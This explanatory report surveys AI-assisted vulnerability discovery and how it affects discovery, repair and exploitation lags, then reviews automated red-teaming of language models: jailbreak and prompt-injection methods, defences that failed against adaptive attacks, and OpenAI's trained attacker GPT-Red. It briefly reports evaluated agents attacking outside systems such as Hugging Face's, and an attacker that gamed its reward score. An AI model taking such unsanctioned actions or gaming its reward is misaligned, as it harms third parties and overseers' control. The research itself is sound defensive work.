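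OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained Heartbleed, released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities on 27 January 2026. The company AISLE had found all twelve with its AI system over the preceding months. It dated three of them to between 1998 and 2000, and traced one back to SSLeay, the library OpenSSL grew from. People had been auditing and fuzzing OpenSSL for years. OpenSSL's developers rated the oldest flaws low in severity. They rated only one of the twelve high, and it affected only version 3.0, released in 2021, and later versions.

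The third case is Copy Fail, another Linux kernel flaw, which let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the finders' own page, describes it as a logic flaw in every Linux distribution shipped since 2017. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*, researcher Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, when it was about nine years old. Theori had come third in the AI Cyber Challenge.

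Theori's team found Copy Fail with its AI code-auditing tool, but only after an initial lead from Lee, according to Hackread's *9-Year-Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability “Copy Fail” Enables Full Root Access*. The flaw Carlini found with a model is a better example of unaided discovery, since Carlini did little more than point the model to one source file after another and ask for vulnerabilities.

Both kernel flaws had gone undetected despite extensive testing. Syzbot, a service that continually fuzzes the kernel, filed 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, according to Lbath and colleagues. But a fuzzer mostly detects crashes, and a logic flaw like Copy Fail can let an attacker in without crashing anything. Triggering the file-sharing flaw required two client machines to act in a particular order, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to produce by chance.

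Software can also have parts that its fuzzers never reach, and a flaw there may be old simply because nobody had tested that code. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a search for flaws in zlib, a widely used compression library that OSS-Fuzz already covered. The existing setup fed random data to one set of functions. The model improved this setup by writing new test programs for about a dozen entry points and building versions of zlib with unusual settings that exposed code hidden in the default build. Its most successful test program found bugs in a legitimate state of the library that occurs only when the operating system is slow to accept data.

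### How often the reports are right

AI-assisted searches vary widely in precision, the share of reports that turn out to be correct. It ranges from nearly all to less than half.

| Search | Reports judged | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to curl, 2025 | Not given | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | 112 | 19.6% |
| XBOW agent, bug-bounty programmes, to June 2025 | 886 | 72% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, to May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% |
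| DeepSeek V4 Pro on one production codebase, October 2026 | Not given | 94.5% |

The Firefox figure is Pesoli and colleagues' calculation, and the others come from Lbath and colleagues' review. The rows are not a fair ranking of the tools. The curl figure covers reports that people chose to send to the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, and many senders had apparently not checked what their chatbot told them. The Mythos figure is based on independent firms' assessments of findings from an organised campaign. The Firefox figure counts only the 22 of 112 reports that qualified as vulnerabilities, so a report could describe a genuine bug and still not count.

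Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, complained in 2025 that most AI-written reports to the project were invalid. Lbath and colleagues note that by October 2026 he was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, although mostly about flaws of low or medium severity.

Careful checking takes time, which can keep real flaws out of the public record. Carlini had not reported several hundred kernel crashes because he had not validated them and did not want to send the maintainers "potential slop". Trail of Bits found that models struggle to decide which bugs are serious enough to report.

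A tool with high precision can also miss nearly all of a program's flaws. Suppose a program has 200 flaws. One tool makes ten reports, nine of them correct, and another makes 300, of which 150 are correct. The first has a precision of 90% but misses 191 flaws. The second has a precision of only 50%, which maintainers would hate, but it misses just 50 flaws. It would shorten the average lag far more than the first, if somebody had time to read its reports.

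In an announcement that LWN quotes, Mozilla wrote that it had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability" that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. This is strong testimony from people who know the code well, but it concerns kinds of flaw. A model could find an example of every kind and still overlook most of the individual flaws. An LWN reader also noted that Mozilla had not published the number of false reports.

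### What agents have done without help

Lbath and colleagues mapped advances up to 7 November 2026 and dated each one. They rated AI systems by how much of the work was left to a person, and counted a system as reaching a level only if most of its results were correct. They called a system's precision "expert" if it matched the published rate for human experts or, where no such rate exists, if about nine in ten results were correct.

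| First shown | What AI systems did on real software |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Carried out search steps that a person specified |
| October 2024 | Planned and ran a whole search, with a person preparing each target or helping when the agent got stuck |
| June 2025 | Found and proved flaws in a given target without help |
| August 2025 | Did the same with expert precision |
| October 2025 | Wrote repairs and checked them without help |
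| April 2026 | Found and proved flaws without help, using models that anyone can download |
| May 2026 | Reached expert precision in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
| July 2026 | Chose their own targets and attacked them |
| September 2026 | Wrote repairs with expert precision |
| October 2026 | Reached expert precision in finding flaws with downloadable models |

The July 2026 entry was an unplanned incident. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked outside systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in them.

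AI agents did much of the work on the map. They searched about 53,000 sources and scored the evidence, and two of the human authors then reviewed every step. The reviewers agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy in 90% of the steps they kept. Some dates are debatable. The June 2025 date for the first unaided discovery relies on XBOW's own report, and the company's staff had reviewed the agent's findings before submitting them. Without that report, the date moves to August 2025.

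The map is good evidence that AI can now search software with very little human labour. The May 2026 step is the most relevant to lags because it concerns code from which earlier searches had already removed the easier flaws. However, it marks when a system first did something reliably and doesn't show how many flaws the system missed.

### Whether old finds mean shorter lags

When AI finds a 22-year-old flaw, it shortens the discovery lag only by the further time somebody else would have taken to find it, and nobody knows how long that would have been. In the constant-rate model, the expected further wait is the same whether the flaw is 22 years old or was released yesterday, so finding an old flaw saves no more time on average than finding a new one.

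If one searcher misses a flaw, another may sometimes find it very soon afterwards. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties independently found the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026. If many people are now running similar tools on the same software, any single find may be only weeks ahead of the next. AI as a whole would then be greatly shortening the time it takes to discover flaws, even though each searcher contributes little.

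Case reports are also a selection of successes. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the flaw Anthropic showcased cost under $50, but Pesoli and colleagues explain that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Whole projects are selected too, because a company that finds a 20-year-old flaw publishes it but usually doesn't report a search of an old program that found nothing. Readers therefore can't count the equally old flaws that AI missed.

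Pesoli and colleagues object to using age as a measure of quality. A 20-year-old error that no attacker can reach may be harmless, while a two-week-old one that anybody can exploit over the internet may be an emergency. The OpenSSL release fits their argument, since its most serious flaw was among the younger ones. AI has still found many serious flaws. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws as high in severity.

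They add that someone may already have known about an old flaw. Government contractors, brokers and criminals have been looking for flaws in mature software for more than two decades, and they rarely publish what they find. A flaw's age shows only that nobody had fixed it in the public code. If someone had been quietly using the OpenSSL or kernel flaws for years, the AI exposed them but was not the first to find them.

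Pesoli and colleagues probably go too far when they write that age alone contributes "almost no information" about the quality of a find. If people have searched a piece of code hard for 20 years, any flaws left in it are likely to be hard to find with the methods they used. But this depends on how much effort went into the search rather than how many years passed, and few projects record that effort. For the nine flaws from CyberGym, at least one kind of earlier search is known, because OSS-Fuzz supports the programs that contained them. Their average age of at least 969 days is arguably better evidence of what AI adds than a flaw ten times as old in code that nobody had tested.

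Evidence that AI finds more flaws within a year of release would be more directly relevant to how long flaws go undiscovered. The closest evidence in these tests comes from the AI Cyber Challenge tasks built around recent code changes, where the systems found 15 flaws that an ordinary fuzzer could not, all in under a week. Developers who ran such a system on every change could, in principle, catch similar flaws before anyone used the software. But the organisers had planted those flaws, and the tasks specified which changes to examine.

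## What public vulnerability records show

Public vulnerability records cover hundreds of thousands of flaws, far more than any test does. But people keep these records to warn users, so most entries give the date a flaw was disclosed and not the date it entered the code. Researchers have worked out the missing dates for some older flaws, which gives a baseline for how long discovery took before people used language models to find flaws.

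### How long flaws lasted before AI search

The most thorough baseline comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who collected 5,914 CVE records from eleven open-source projects. The flaws had been in the code for about four years on average (1,501 days) when developers fixed them, and the median was about three years. Nobody had identified the change that introduced most of these flaws, so the researchers used the fix and the project's version history to estimate when each was introduced. On 1,171 flaws with a known origin, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Its errors for individual flaws were often much larger, so it is useful only for averages.

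| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | 8.7 | 8.9 |

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, except for the oldest 2%. The constant-rate model predicts this distribution, so the model is a reasonable first approximation for the years before AI search. Within a project, the type of flaw made no clear difference to how long it lasted. Memory errors in Linux, Firefox and Chromium lasted about as long as other flaws.

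The average lifetime of flaws also grew by about 43 days a year. Developers might have been removing old flaws faster than they added new ones, or adding flaws as fast as ever while the software aged. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered the second explanation more likely because the distribution of lifetimes kept its shape as the average rose. Under either explanation, the age of flaws at discovery can rise without any change in how people search for them.

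Other studies give broadly similar figures. GitHub's estimate is 218 weeks, also about four years, but *2020 State of the Octoverse* warns that this is probably too high because developers often mark a fix as applying to every version before a certain one. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) covers 549 Android flaws and puts their average lifetime between 2.4 and 3.7 years. Half of the 3,663 flaws in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* went unfixed for more than a year.

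Attackers had found some of these flaws before anyone disclosed them. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which attackers exploited unknown flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. In those cases, the recorded lifetime overstates how long discovery took.

### What fuzzing services changed

The closest precedent for AI search is the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) analysed 23,907 bugs that the service found in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), a later study of the service, reports that the 2021 study found median times of 5 days to detect a bug and 5.3 days to fix it.

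The five-day and four-year figures are not comparable. OSS-Fuzz dates a bug by looking for the range of changes in which the program began to fail, and it can look back only as far as its own history of testing the project. The 324-day median that Wang and colleagues cite for vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects is probably measured from an earlier starting point. Most of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found were also fairly mild. Ding and Le Goues found that 52% mainly made a program crash or run out of resources, and only 2% let it write past the end of a buffer.

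Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzing to first raise the average lifetime of flaws, as fuzzers uncovered a batch of very old ones, and then lower it, as fuzzers caught new flaws soon after programmers wrote them. They compared memory flaws in Linux, the kind fuzzers are suited to finding, with other Linux flaws up to 2020. The two trends looked the same, and neither showed a surge or a decline.

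One possible reason is that the flaws found fastest rarely reach the CVE list. Ding and Le Goues found that people seldom requested CVE records for OSS-Fuzz bugs, even when the bugs were security flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year, each taking four years to find, and a fuzzer then starts catching 60 of them within days. The average lag falls to about 1.6 years, but if only the other 40 flaws get CVE records, the average in the public list is still four years. AI search inside software companies could be hidden from the records in the same way, since a flaw that a model catches before release never gets a public record.

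OSS-Fuzz also found bugs in occasional bursts between long quiet periods, and the bursts may have surprised developers. About 22% of the bugs were still open when Ding and Le Goues collected their data, and these had been open for a median of 437 days. Developers had not fixed 86% of the bugs they could not reliably reproduce, compared with 12% of the rest.

### The surge of 2026

Lbath and colleagues looked for changes in a decade of public records, using the CVE List as it stood on 31 October 2026. They compared the first ten months of 2026 with the same months of 2025, and added data from other sources on fixes, public attack code and attacks.

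| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 by the end of October |
| Share of records rated critical or high | 46% | 56% from July to October |

The number of new records nearly quadrupled within the year, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. It rose for every class of flaw and for about two-thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVE records. Records that companies and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as bug-bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Until 2025, third-party records grew faster. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have gained the most from AI search so far.

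Among records where the flaw's age was available, reports of serious flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Much of that increase reflects the general surge in reports, since October's total was about 4.3 times the 2025 monthly average. But the share of old flaws among these records also rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points.

This rise in the share of old flaws is more informative than the count. In the constant-rate model, making a search ten times faster at finding every flaw hardly changes the average age of the flaws it finds in the first year. The larger share therefore suggests that people have started to find flaws that earlier methods kept missing, though they may simply be choosing older code to search. Software is probably ageing too slowly to explain the rise. In a distribution like the one Alexopoulos and colleagues found,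 adding 43 days to the average lifetime would raise the share of flaws over ten years old by less than one percentage point.

At least the part of the surge made up of old flaws must come from better or more extensive searching, because code from 2026 cannot contain ten-year-old flaws. The rest could partly come from new code. Programmers now produce a great deal of code with AI, and if they are adding more flaws, the number of records would rise even if discovery lags stayed the same.

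### How few records have an age or name a tool

Lbath and colleagues could determine the age of the flaw for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the others. To date a flaw, they needed to know which release introduced it and when that release came out. Outside the kernel, they could do this for Windows, open-source packages and some other software with dated releases, so the flaws they could date there are not a random sample.

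The most useful figure would be the share of each year's new flaws that searchers find within a year of release. The shortage of dates also makes this impossible to calculate for software in general, since 97% of records outside the kernel don't include the flaw's age.

It is just as hard to attribute the surge to AI. Records that name an AI system made up 2.4% to 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026, and they account for only about 2,000 of the 50,000 additional records. These figures are a minimum, because only 43% of the year's records name any finder, and a person who used a model may take the credit alone.

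Credits for finding flaws provide some indirect evidence of AI's role. The share going to people and teams with no earlier credit had been falling since 2022, but it rose from 51% in 2025 to 70% in 2026. AI tools that let inexperienced people find real flaws would have this effect, as would a change in how freely the issuing organisations give out records and credits. Six of those organisations (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft) supplied two-thirds of the increase. The timing and breadth of the surge make AI the most likely main cause, but the records don't establish how much of it AI caused.

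### Companies that had Mythos Preview first

A better way to isolate the effect of AI is to compare companies that had a powerful model with companies that did not. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes this comparison using Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed in June.

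The main comparison group was 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models. Mosk counted the vulnerabilities each company disclosed per month from October 2025 to September 2026, then compared the change at the 13 companies with access to the change at the Chinese companies. Before the launch, the 13 companies each disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities per month. Access raised that number by an estimated 120%, or about 36 more per company per month.

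Mosk also estimated the rise for several overlapping types of flaw. The percentages below follow from the regression coefficients.

| Type of flaw | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| High impact | 151% |
| Confirmable by an automatic test | 128% |
| Anything other than a memory flaw | 116% |
| Exploitable remotely without an account | 111% |
| Confirmable only by understanding the software's purpose | 105% |
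| Memory flaw | 90% |
| Present in many releases | 79% |

Every type of flaw rose, but the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the order of the rows means little. Missing permission checks, broken logins and other flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as memory flaws. Many people had expected AI to find mainly memory flaws, because a crash is easy to check. The results count against the idea that AI search is confined to crashes, though they don't show what proportion of each type the search missed.

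The last row is this study's closest measure of a flaw's age. Mosk could not see when a flaw entered closed-source code, and so used the number of affected releases as a substitute. Flaws affecting many releases rose by slightly less than flaws overall. This does not support the idea that access to the model especially increased the discovery of long-lived flaws, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

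### How far to trust the comparison

The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison group. When Mosk used 26 large companies from outside China instead, the estimated rise was only about 40%. That comparison ended in May, just two months after the launch, because some of the 26 might have joined in June. Anthropic had also given more than 40 unnamed organisations access in April, so a few of the 26 may have had the model all along, which would make the estimate too low. A statistical method that gives more weight to companies with many disclosures produced a higher estimate, a rise of about 210% relative to the Chinese companies. Access probably had a substantial effect, but the evidence is not precise enough to support "more than doubled".

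Anthropic did not choose the companies at random. They make some of the world's most widely used software and might have increased their disclosures in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no significant difference in trend before March, and no effect when applying the same method to a pretend launch in April 2025. Those checks make a gradual divergence less likely, but they don't rule out some other change in spring 2026 that affected large American companies more than Chinese router makers.

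The list of finders gives reason to suspect such a change. Flaws that the companies credited to their own staff rose from about 4 per company per month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped them. Those finds accounted for only about a third of the overall rise. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from people with no credits in 2024, some of whom may have been using publicly available models. If so, part of the 120% reflects AI search in general rather than access to this model.

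Disclosure rules also differ. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and has restricted what anyone may publish before a fix. A constant difference in rules does not bias the result, because Mosk compared growth rates. Stricter rules in 2026 would bias it, but Chinese companies published more of their own flaws after the launch than before it.

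Disclosures are also only a proxy for discoveries, which nobody outside the companies can count. A company could cause a surge in disclosures by publishing flaws it had known about for years. Mosk tested for this by measuring the time between when a CVE identifier was reserved and when the flaw was published. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws that had waited more than three months did not become more common, so companies were probably not clearing a backlog. The test would miss a backlog if companies reserve an identifier only once the fix is ready.

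Disclosure often comes long after discovery. Sridharkumar and colleagues studied 20,951 CVE entries with traces on GitHub and found an average of 219 days between the first trace and publication. Among the 94 slow cases they studied closely, the median wait was 9 days for a fix but 619 days for disclosure. The 2026 counts therefore include some earlier discoveries and omit many recent ones. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most still undisclosed at the time. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month, so the model's effect on discovery may be much larger than its effect on the records.

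### Where the outside researchers went

Independent researchers had long searched the same companies' code, often for bug bounties. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on the 13 companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws as the other in the code of other vendors outside China. Researchers who had worked only on the 13 companies' code were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they had apparently moved to other software rather than stopping.

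This may shorten lags in software that the companies' AI search did not cover. It could also lengthen lags for flaws in the companies' own code that the model cannot detect, because finding them depends on people continuing to look. In the earlier example, the hard flaws took twice as long to find once people halved their effort.

So far that risk looks limited. For the 981 researchers who had found most of their flaws in the companies' code, the fall amounts to about one flaw each every two years, or roughly 40 a month in total. Newcomers more than made up for it, and some of the fall may be part of a decline that began in 2025. The researchers seem to have changed whose code they searched without switching to kinds of flaw that are harder for AI to find, since their reports of memory flaws and of other flaws rose by similar amounts.

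### Why the zero-day share fell

Mosk counted a flaw as a zero-day if attackers were exploiting it by the day it was published. After the launch, the share of zero-days among the 13 companies' disclosures fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and by about 60% relative to the other large companies. The drop alone does not show that the companies had begun to find flaws before attackers could use them.

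However, the companies had about four zero-days a month both before and after the launch. The share fell because the number of disclosures rose. Four zero-days among 377 disclosures a month is 1.1%, and four among 845 is 0.5%. Mosk recognises this and describes the fall as dilution.

If AI is finding the flaws that attackers would have used next, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Six months is probably too short to see this, since attackers had developed many of the attacks before the launch. With only about four cases a month, the data could rule out a doubling of attacks on the companies but not a moderate rise or fall. The Chinese comparison is particularly weak here. Only eight of those companies' flaws came under known attack within three months of publication, partly because evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically surfaces much later.

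### How often searchers find the same flaw

Independent rediscovery is another clue to the remaining lag. The older estimate that 5.7% of privately held zero-days are independently rediscovered each year implies an expected wait of about 17 years. By contrast, three parties reported the PHP flaw of October 2026 within six weeks. Lbath and colleagues report that attackers tried to exploit that flaw before the agreed publication date.

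The contrast is less conclusive than it looks. At the older rate, a newly found flaw has about a 0.7% chance of being found again within six weeks and about a 1 in 44,000 chance of being found twice more in that time. But people disclosed nearly 90,000 flaws in the first ten months of 2026. If the older rate applied to all of them, about two would be found three times by chance.

Maintainers' behaviour is better evidence that rediscovery has become common. According to Lbath and colleagues, the Linux developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. This policy makes sense only if the developers expect someone else with a similar tool to find the same bug soon.

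Organisations that receive reports could settle the matter by calculating a proper rate of rediscovery from the duplicates they get. If 30% of newly reported flaws were found again within 90 days, the expected wait for a second finder would be about eight months instead of 17 years. This rate would apply mainly to flaws that current models find easily.

### Times to fix and to attack

Repair times have hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. The median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it included only 28 fixed flaws. Chrome's developers became slightly faster at fixing flaws, and took a median of 16 to 26 days when the report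 named an AI system.

The first of these measures may not be very sensitive. Vendors with a 120-day deadline have a reason to finish shortly before it, however busy they are, and none of the sampled advisories credited an AI system. Mosk also found no slowdown at the companies with Mythos Preview, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still passed fixes on to their users in a median of one day.

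Attacks have not become noticeably faster. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. For flaws that entered the catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and entry was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public attack code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

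The security company Mandiant found that in 2018 and 2019, attackers first exploited flaws an average of 63 days after the fix. The average fell to 5 days by 2023, and Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attacks began an average of 7 days before the fix. But another security company, VulnCheck, found no change in the share of flaws that attackers were exploiting by the day of disclosure.

Both can be right, because an average and a share measure different things. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, starting 20 days before the fix for three of them and 10 days after it for the other seven. On average, exploitation starts 1 day after the fix. If the three early attacks instead start 60 days before the fix, the average shifts to 11 days before it, but the share of flaws exploited before the fix is still 30%.

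AI is also unlikely to explain most of Mandiant's trend because, as Lbath and colleagues point out, the fall from 63 days to 5 came before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. VulnCheck's flat series and the CISA catalogue are better evidence on whether AI has sped up attacks, at least those that someone has detected and reported.

### Found but not fixed

Measurements of repair time leave out flaws that nobody has repaired. A vendor that fixes ten flaws in 100 days each and ignores 90 others has a median repair time of 100 days. Lbath and colleagues therefore also compared how many reports led to a fix.

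| Source of the reports | How developers received them | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through a service they had joined | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, to October 2026 | Selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system, to February 2026 | Selected reports | 62 | 58% |
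| Syzbot, within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm, to November 2026 | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits, to November 2026 | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW on the bounty platform HackerOne, to June 2025 | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Syzbot's low share shows that the problem is older than AI search. The programmes also differ in the software they cover and in the severity and accuracy of their reports, so the way developers received the reports may not explain the difference in shares. The newest reports have had little time to lead to fixes, and Anthropic's 5% may well rise, but a large number of reports had not yet made anyone safer.

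Users can stay exposed to flaws for as long as before even when the discovery lag is much shorter. Suppose people would have found 100 flaws in a library after four years and fixed them at once. An AI search finds all of them after one year, but the maintainers have time to fix only 25, and the other 75 stay in the library for three more years. The discovery lag has fallen by three-quarters for every flaw, but the period of exposure hasn't changed for 75 of them. The risk from those 75 may even have grown, since more people now know about them. For example, OSS-Fuzz normally publishes its reports after 90 days even if nobody has fixed the bug.

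The gap is smaller when the people searching also own the code. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. The companies in Project Glasswing were in a similar position, which may be why their repair times held steady while volunteer maintainers fell behind. These companies' experience is a poor guide to what happens when someone sends thousands of reports to a small open-source project.

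Users still have to install each fix, and releasing one gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Lbath and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Mythos Preview turned public browser fixes into working attacks within hours. Large organisations can take more than six months to get a fix for desktop software onto 90% of their machines. Verizon, the telecoms company, reported that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Automatic updates help, though perhaps less than expected. In an older measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, half had the fix after 27 days with silent updates and 41 days with manual ones.

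## Experiments comparing automated attackers with human red-teamers

AI agents are too new to have a long public record of flaws, so most evidence on automated searches for flaws comes from experiments. Two large comparisons with human red-teamers seem to contradict each other. In October 2025 people beat an automated search, and in July 2026 an automated attacker beat people by a wide margin. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted success.

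### How models came to attack models

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues had one model write test cases for another. OpenAI counts this paper among early efforts that either prompted a model to attack or trained it on narrow goals in a few settings.

Other researchers borrowed a method from image recognition, where simple algorithms fool programs far more reliably than people can. Against a language model, such an algorithm adjusts a string of text step by step until the target complies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that one well-known version makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). These algorithms also often need access to the target's internal workings, which the owners of commercial models don't give to outsiders.

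Prompted attackers, which are ordinary language models told to play the attacker, don't need that access. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes two such methods, PAIR, which refines one attack at a time, and TAP, which branches into several versions and drops the unpromising ones.

By early 2025, language models prompted to act as attackers were nearly as successful as people against at least one model. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* that two attacking models got GPT-4o to comply with 91% and 93% of the harmful requests in a standard test set, compared with 98% for people. The attacking models often counted a reply as a success when it looked alarming but contained nothing harmful, so the researchers had a separate model judge the replies.

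Researchers next trained attackers by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model after each batch of attempts to make rewarded behavior more likely. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. The company therefore proposed a training method meant to make attacks both varied and successful.

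*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training such an attacker has typically taken tens of thousands of queries to the target model, and that the resulting attacker often does badly against a different model.

### Twelve defences and 500 people

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of the defences add protective instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on examples of attacks, and some put a filter around the model. The remaining two defences assume the attacker does not know something, such as a secret word that the model should still be able to repeat after reading the suspicious text.

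Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tried a fixed list of old attacks, or an algorithm that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead chose, for each defence, the attack they thought most likely to beat it. They drew on four families:

- Gradient methods, which use the target's internal workings to adjust the text
- Reinforcement learning
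- Search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks found so far
- People

Most of the 12 defences failed in more than 90% of test cases. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed test, but the automated search succeeded against it in 96% of cases. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to raise its score without breaking the defence. In one run, the attacker earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it but revealed nothing about the defence.

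The team collected human attacks through an online contest with more than 500 participants. The overall winner received $8,000, and the shortest working attack in each challenge earned $200. The contest covered only five of the 12 defences. The models appeared under false names, and participants didn't know that a defence might be in place. Even so, at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

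Human red-teamers and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The humans, as a group, succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Nasr and colleagues concluded that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones, and that nobody could yet rely on automation alone to expose every vulnerability.

The evidence that humans outperform the search is weaker than those two percentages make it look. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run. Of the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge these problems and expect that the search would have done considerably better with several independent runs. The contest's clearest finding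 is that at least one person in a large crowd can succeed in almost any scenario.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models.

In each training exercise, GPT-Red can test drafts on the defending model and revise them before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack counts towards the reward. In a separate test using an attacker without special training, OpenAI found that revising an attack after each failure worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker was allowed many queries.

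GPT-Red earns a reward only if its attack uses nothing beyond what a real attacker could control. That might include part of a web page but not the search tool that retrieves it. Programs and language models check each submission against the rules. In jailbreak exercises, they also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask for a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information. Without such checks, GPT-Red would probably spend much of its training learning to exploit the exercise.

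Early attackers trained against a single defender settled on a few strategies. OpenAI then trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. In smaller trials, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and recovered when the attacker found a new one. An early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed models, and the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others. It had apparently learned to look for weaknesses specific to each target.

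### GPT-Red against human attacks

OpenAI used a public contest for its comparison with people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with a prize fund of $40,000. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios specified a harmful action for the agent to take. In most of them, the attack also had to keep the agent from revealing the action in its final reply to the user.

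The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so people showed no sign of running out of working attacks. But many of these attacks were very similar. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

OpenAI built a copy of the contest, removed the human attacks, and had GPT-Red write its own against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on the contest's scenarios. OpenAI reports that it succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

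The same experiment also tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. When it had to write a single attack without first trying it on the target, it did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still.

OpenAI says in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider.

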